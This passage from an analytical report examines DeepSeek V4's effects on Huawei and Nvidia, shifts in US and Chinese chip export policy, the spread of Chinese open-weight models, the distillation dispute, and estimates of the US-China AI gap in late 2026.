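V4 also runs partly on Huawei chips, WTOP reported, and DeepSeek let Chinese chipmakers, but not American ones, test it before release. This was progress for Huawei, but running a finished model is much easier than training one. AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia* warns against concluding that Huawei can replace Nvidia for the most advanced training, or that its software is as good. Adapting V4 gives Huawei's engineers a demanding model for testing and improving their products, and other Chinese companies can share the benefit.

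Graylin and colleagues give a reason for the same caution. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference said that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that Chinese laboratories still trained their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which they used through partners outside China. Engineers also had to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips, which a count of chips doesn't reflect.

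Analysts drew opposite lessons from V4. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought it showed that the American lead was holding and that export controls were working. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, described an "upward spiral" in which chip shortages lead to more efficient methods, which support open models and then new products. The gap should have shrunk if the controls had sped up Chinese AI as a whole, and grown if they had crippled it. DeepSeek's own estimate of a three to six month lag doesn't fit either extreme very well. It is also only one estimate, and the lag would depend on how fast American companies were moving.

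Lee returned to the subject in 2026 with a Substack post, *When the Constraint Becomes the Strategy*, which the Shanghai collection's editors recommended as a broader view of its themes. The title suggests she still thought shortages were shaping Chinese AI as well as holding it back, but it doesn't show how she weighed the two effects. DeepSeek is a small part of her work. According to DigiChina, she has written for *Foreign Affairs*, the *Financial Times* and *Nature*, and her projects at ASPI cover topics including multinational companies' strategies in China and the Chinese health economy.

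### Changes in chip sales

US chip export policy tightened after DeepSeek's rise, then partly loosened. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 in 2025, but in January 2026 it began to consider some sales of more powerful chips case by case, with a 25% charge. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, also benefited. Its MI325X, which had faced a presumption of licence denial, now qualified for individual review, and AMD could sell the weaker MI308 without special approval, according to The Next Web (2026).

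Reports differ on what Trump's visit to Beijing in May changed. The Next Web reported that the export rules were largely unchanged, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls had not been a major topic. Counterpoint thought the meetings had reopened a controlled route for about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell. Both accounts could be accurate, because the existing rules let officials approve more sales case by case.

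Beijing also limited purchases in 2025, ordering a security review of the H20 and asking Chinese AI companies to buy foreign chips only when they had to. Both governments' policies therefore pushed Chinese companies to use local chips, which makes it harder to say how much of Huawei's new business came from American controls.

### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

DeepSeek's clearest influence was on how Chinese companies release their models. R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and others released strong models this way, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best ones closed.

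The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, in which Chinese open models' share rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by late 2025. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, so its users are more likely than most to compare prices and switch. The figure is impressive evidence of what developers choose when switching is easy, but it leaves out people who use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app, so it does not measure China's share of all AI use.

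In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3 at the Shanghai conference. A staff member at its stand told Samm Sacks of the think tank New America that this was "the next DeepSeek moment". Sacks recalls this in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* and adds that the model caused an uproar among American policymakers. The Trump administration was reportedly trying to keep Chinese open-weight models out of the US market, according to the Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026).

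It is uncertain whether China's companies will keep giving away their best models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, gave two reasons for doubt. Larger models cost more to train, so companies need more revenue, and more capable models are more dangerous to release. But she thought Xi Jinping's speech at the conference showed he was not ready to abandon open models, because their popularity could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

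The companies' finances support her first reason. Graylin found that Chinese companies earned little at home from text models and increasingly relied on foreign customers. DeepSeek, which High-Flyer had once funded alone, was now partly state-owned and had no conventional business model. Laboratory leaders told him the government was not pressing them to close their models, but Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported that Beijing was considering restricting exports of advanced models. Graylin could not tell whether the companies were uninformed, officials disagreed, or the plan was narrower than it sounded.

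### The dispute over distillation

Distillation may instead explain some of this progress. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model can gain skills this way with much less compute than it would need to discover them by trial and error, as R1-Zero did in mathematics.

OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek of unfairly building on their models. Around the time of V4's release, the White House's science and technology office accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese, of extracting knowledge from American models on a large scale. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

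In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. They have a point, since AI companies commonly use it and it is not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models' outputs to build competitors. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

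Outsiders cannot easily settle this. Zegart pointed out that DeepSeek published its model's parameters but not its training data. American companies can see how accounts use their systems, so they may have better evidence, but they also compete with the companies they accuse. Distillation does not explain V3's design savings, such as its compressed memory, because a model's answers do not reveal how to build those. It could explain part of later models' performance. If so, some of what looks like Chinese efficiency depends on access to American models, and Chinese laboratories would lose ground without that access.

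### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of the gap have varied widely, sometimes within weeks. In December 2025, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) judged that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or passed their global counterparts. The next month, AI leaders from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed the chip controls among other things. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) quotes an analyst who suspected they were lobbying Beijing for permission to buy Nvidia's chips.

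By June, Chi Zhang, a manager at Alibaba Cloud, put China's best models "100 days behind" in ability, as Shen (2026) reported for the *South China Morning Post*. That is close to the lower end of DeepSeek's own estimate for V4. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, went further, saying that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was as good as the "currently available models" from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. The words "currently available" matter because American laboratories have stronger unreleased models. In August, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) also described Chinese models as catching up.

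As of December 2026, the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind them. That gap is small given how few advanced chips China makes, though Chinese companies also use foreign ones. It may be easier to stay a few months behind than to take the lead, because a follower can learn from published methods and distill the leading models.

A single ranking also leaves out much of what Chinese companies and officials want from AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' other priorities to both shortages and government policy. The executives and investors Shen quotes thought China was ahead in getting AI applications to ordinary users, though they warned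 that its AI companies looked overvalued. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, was more doubtful. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), recorded in October, he distinguished the race to build the most capable models from the races to spread AI at home and abroad, and explained why China's lead in adoption may be smaller than many people assume.
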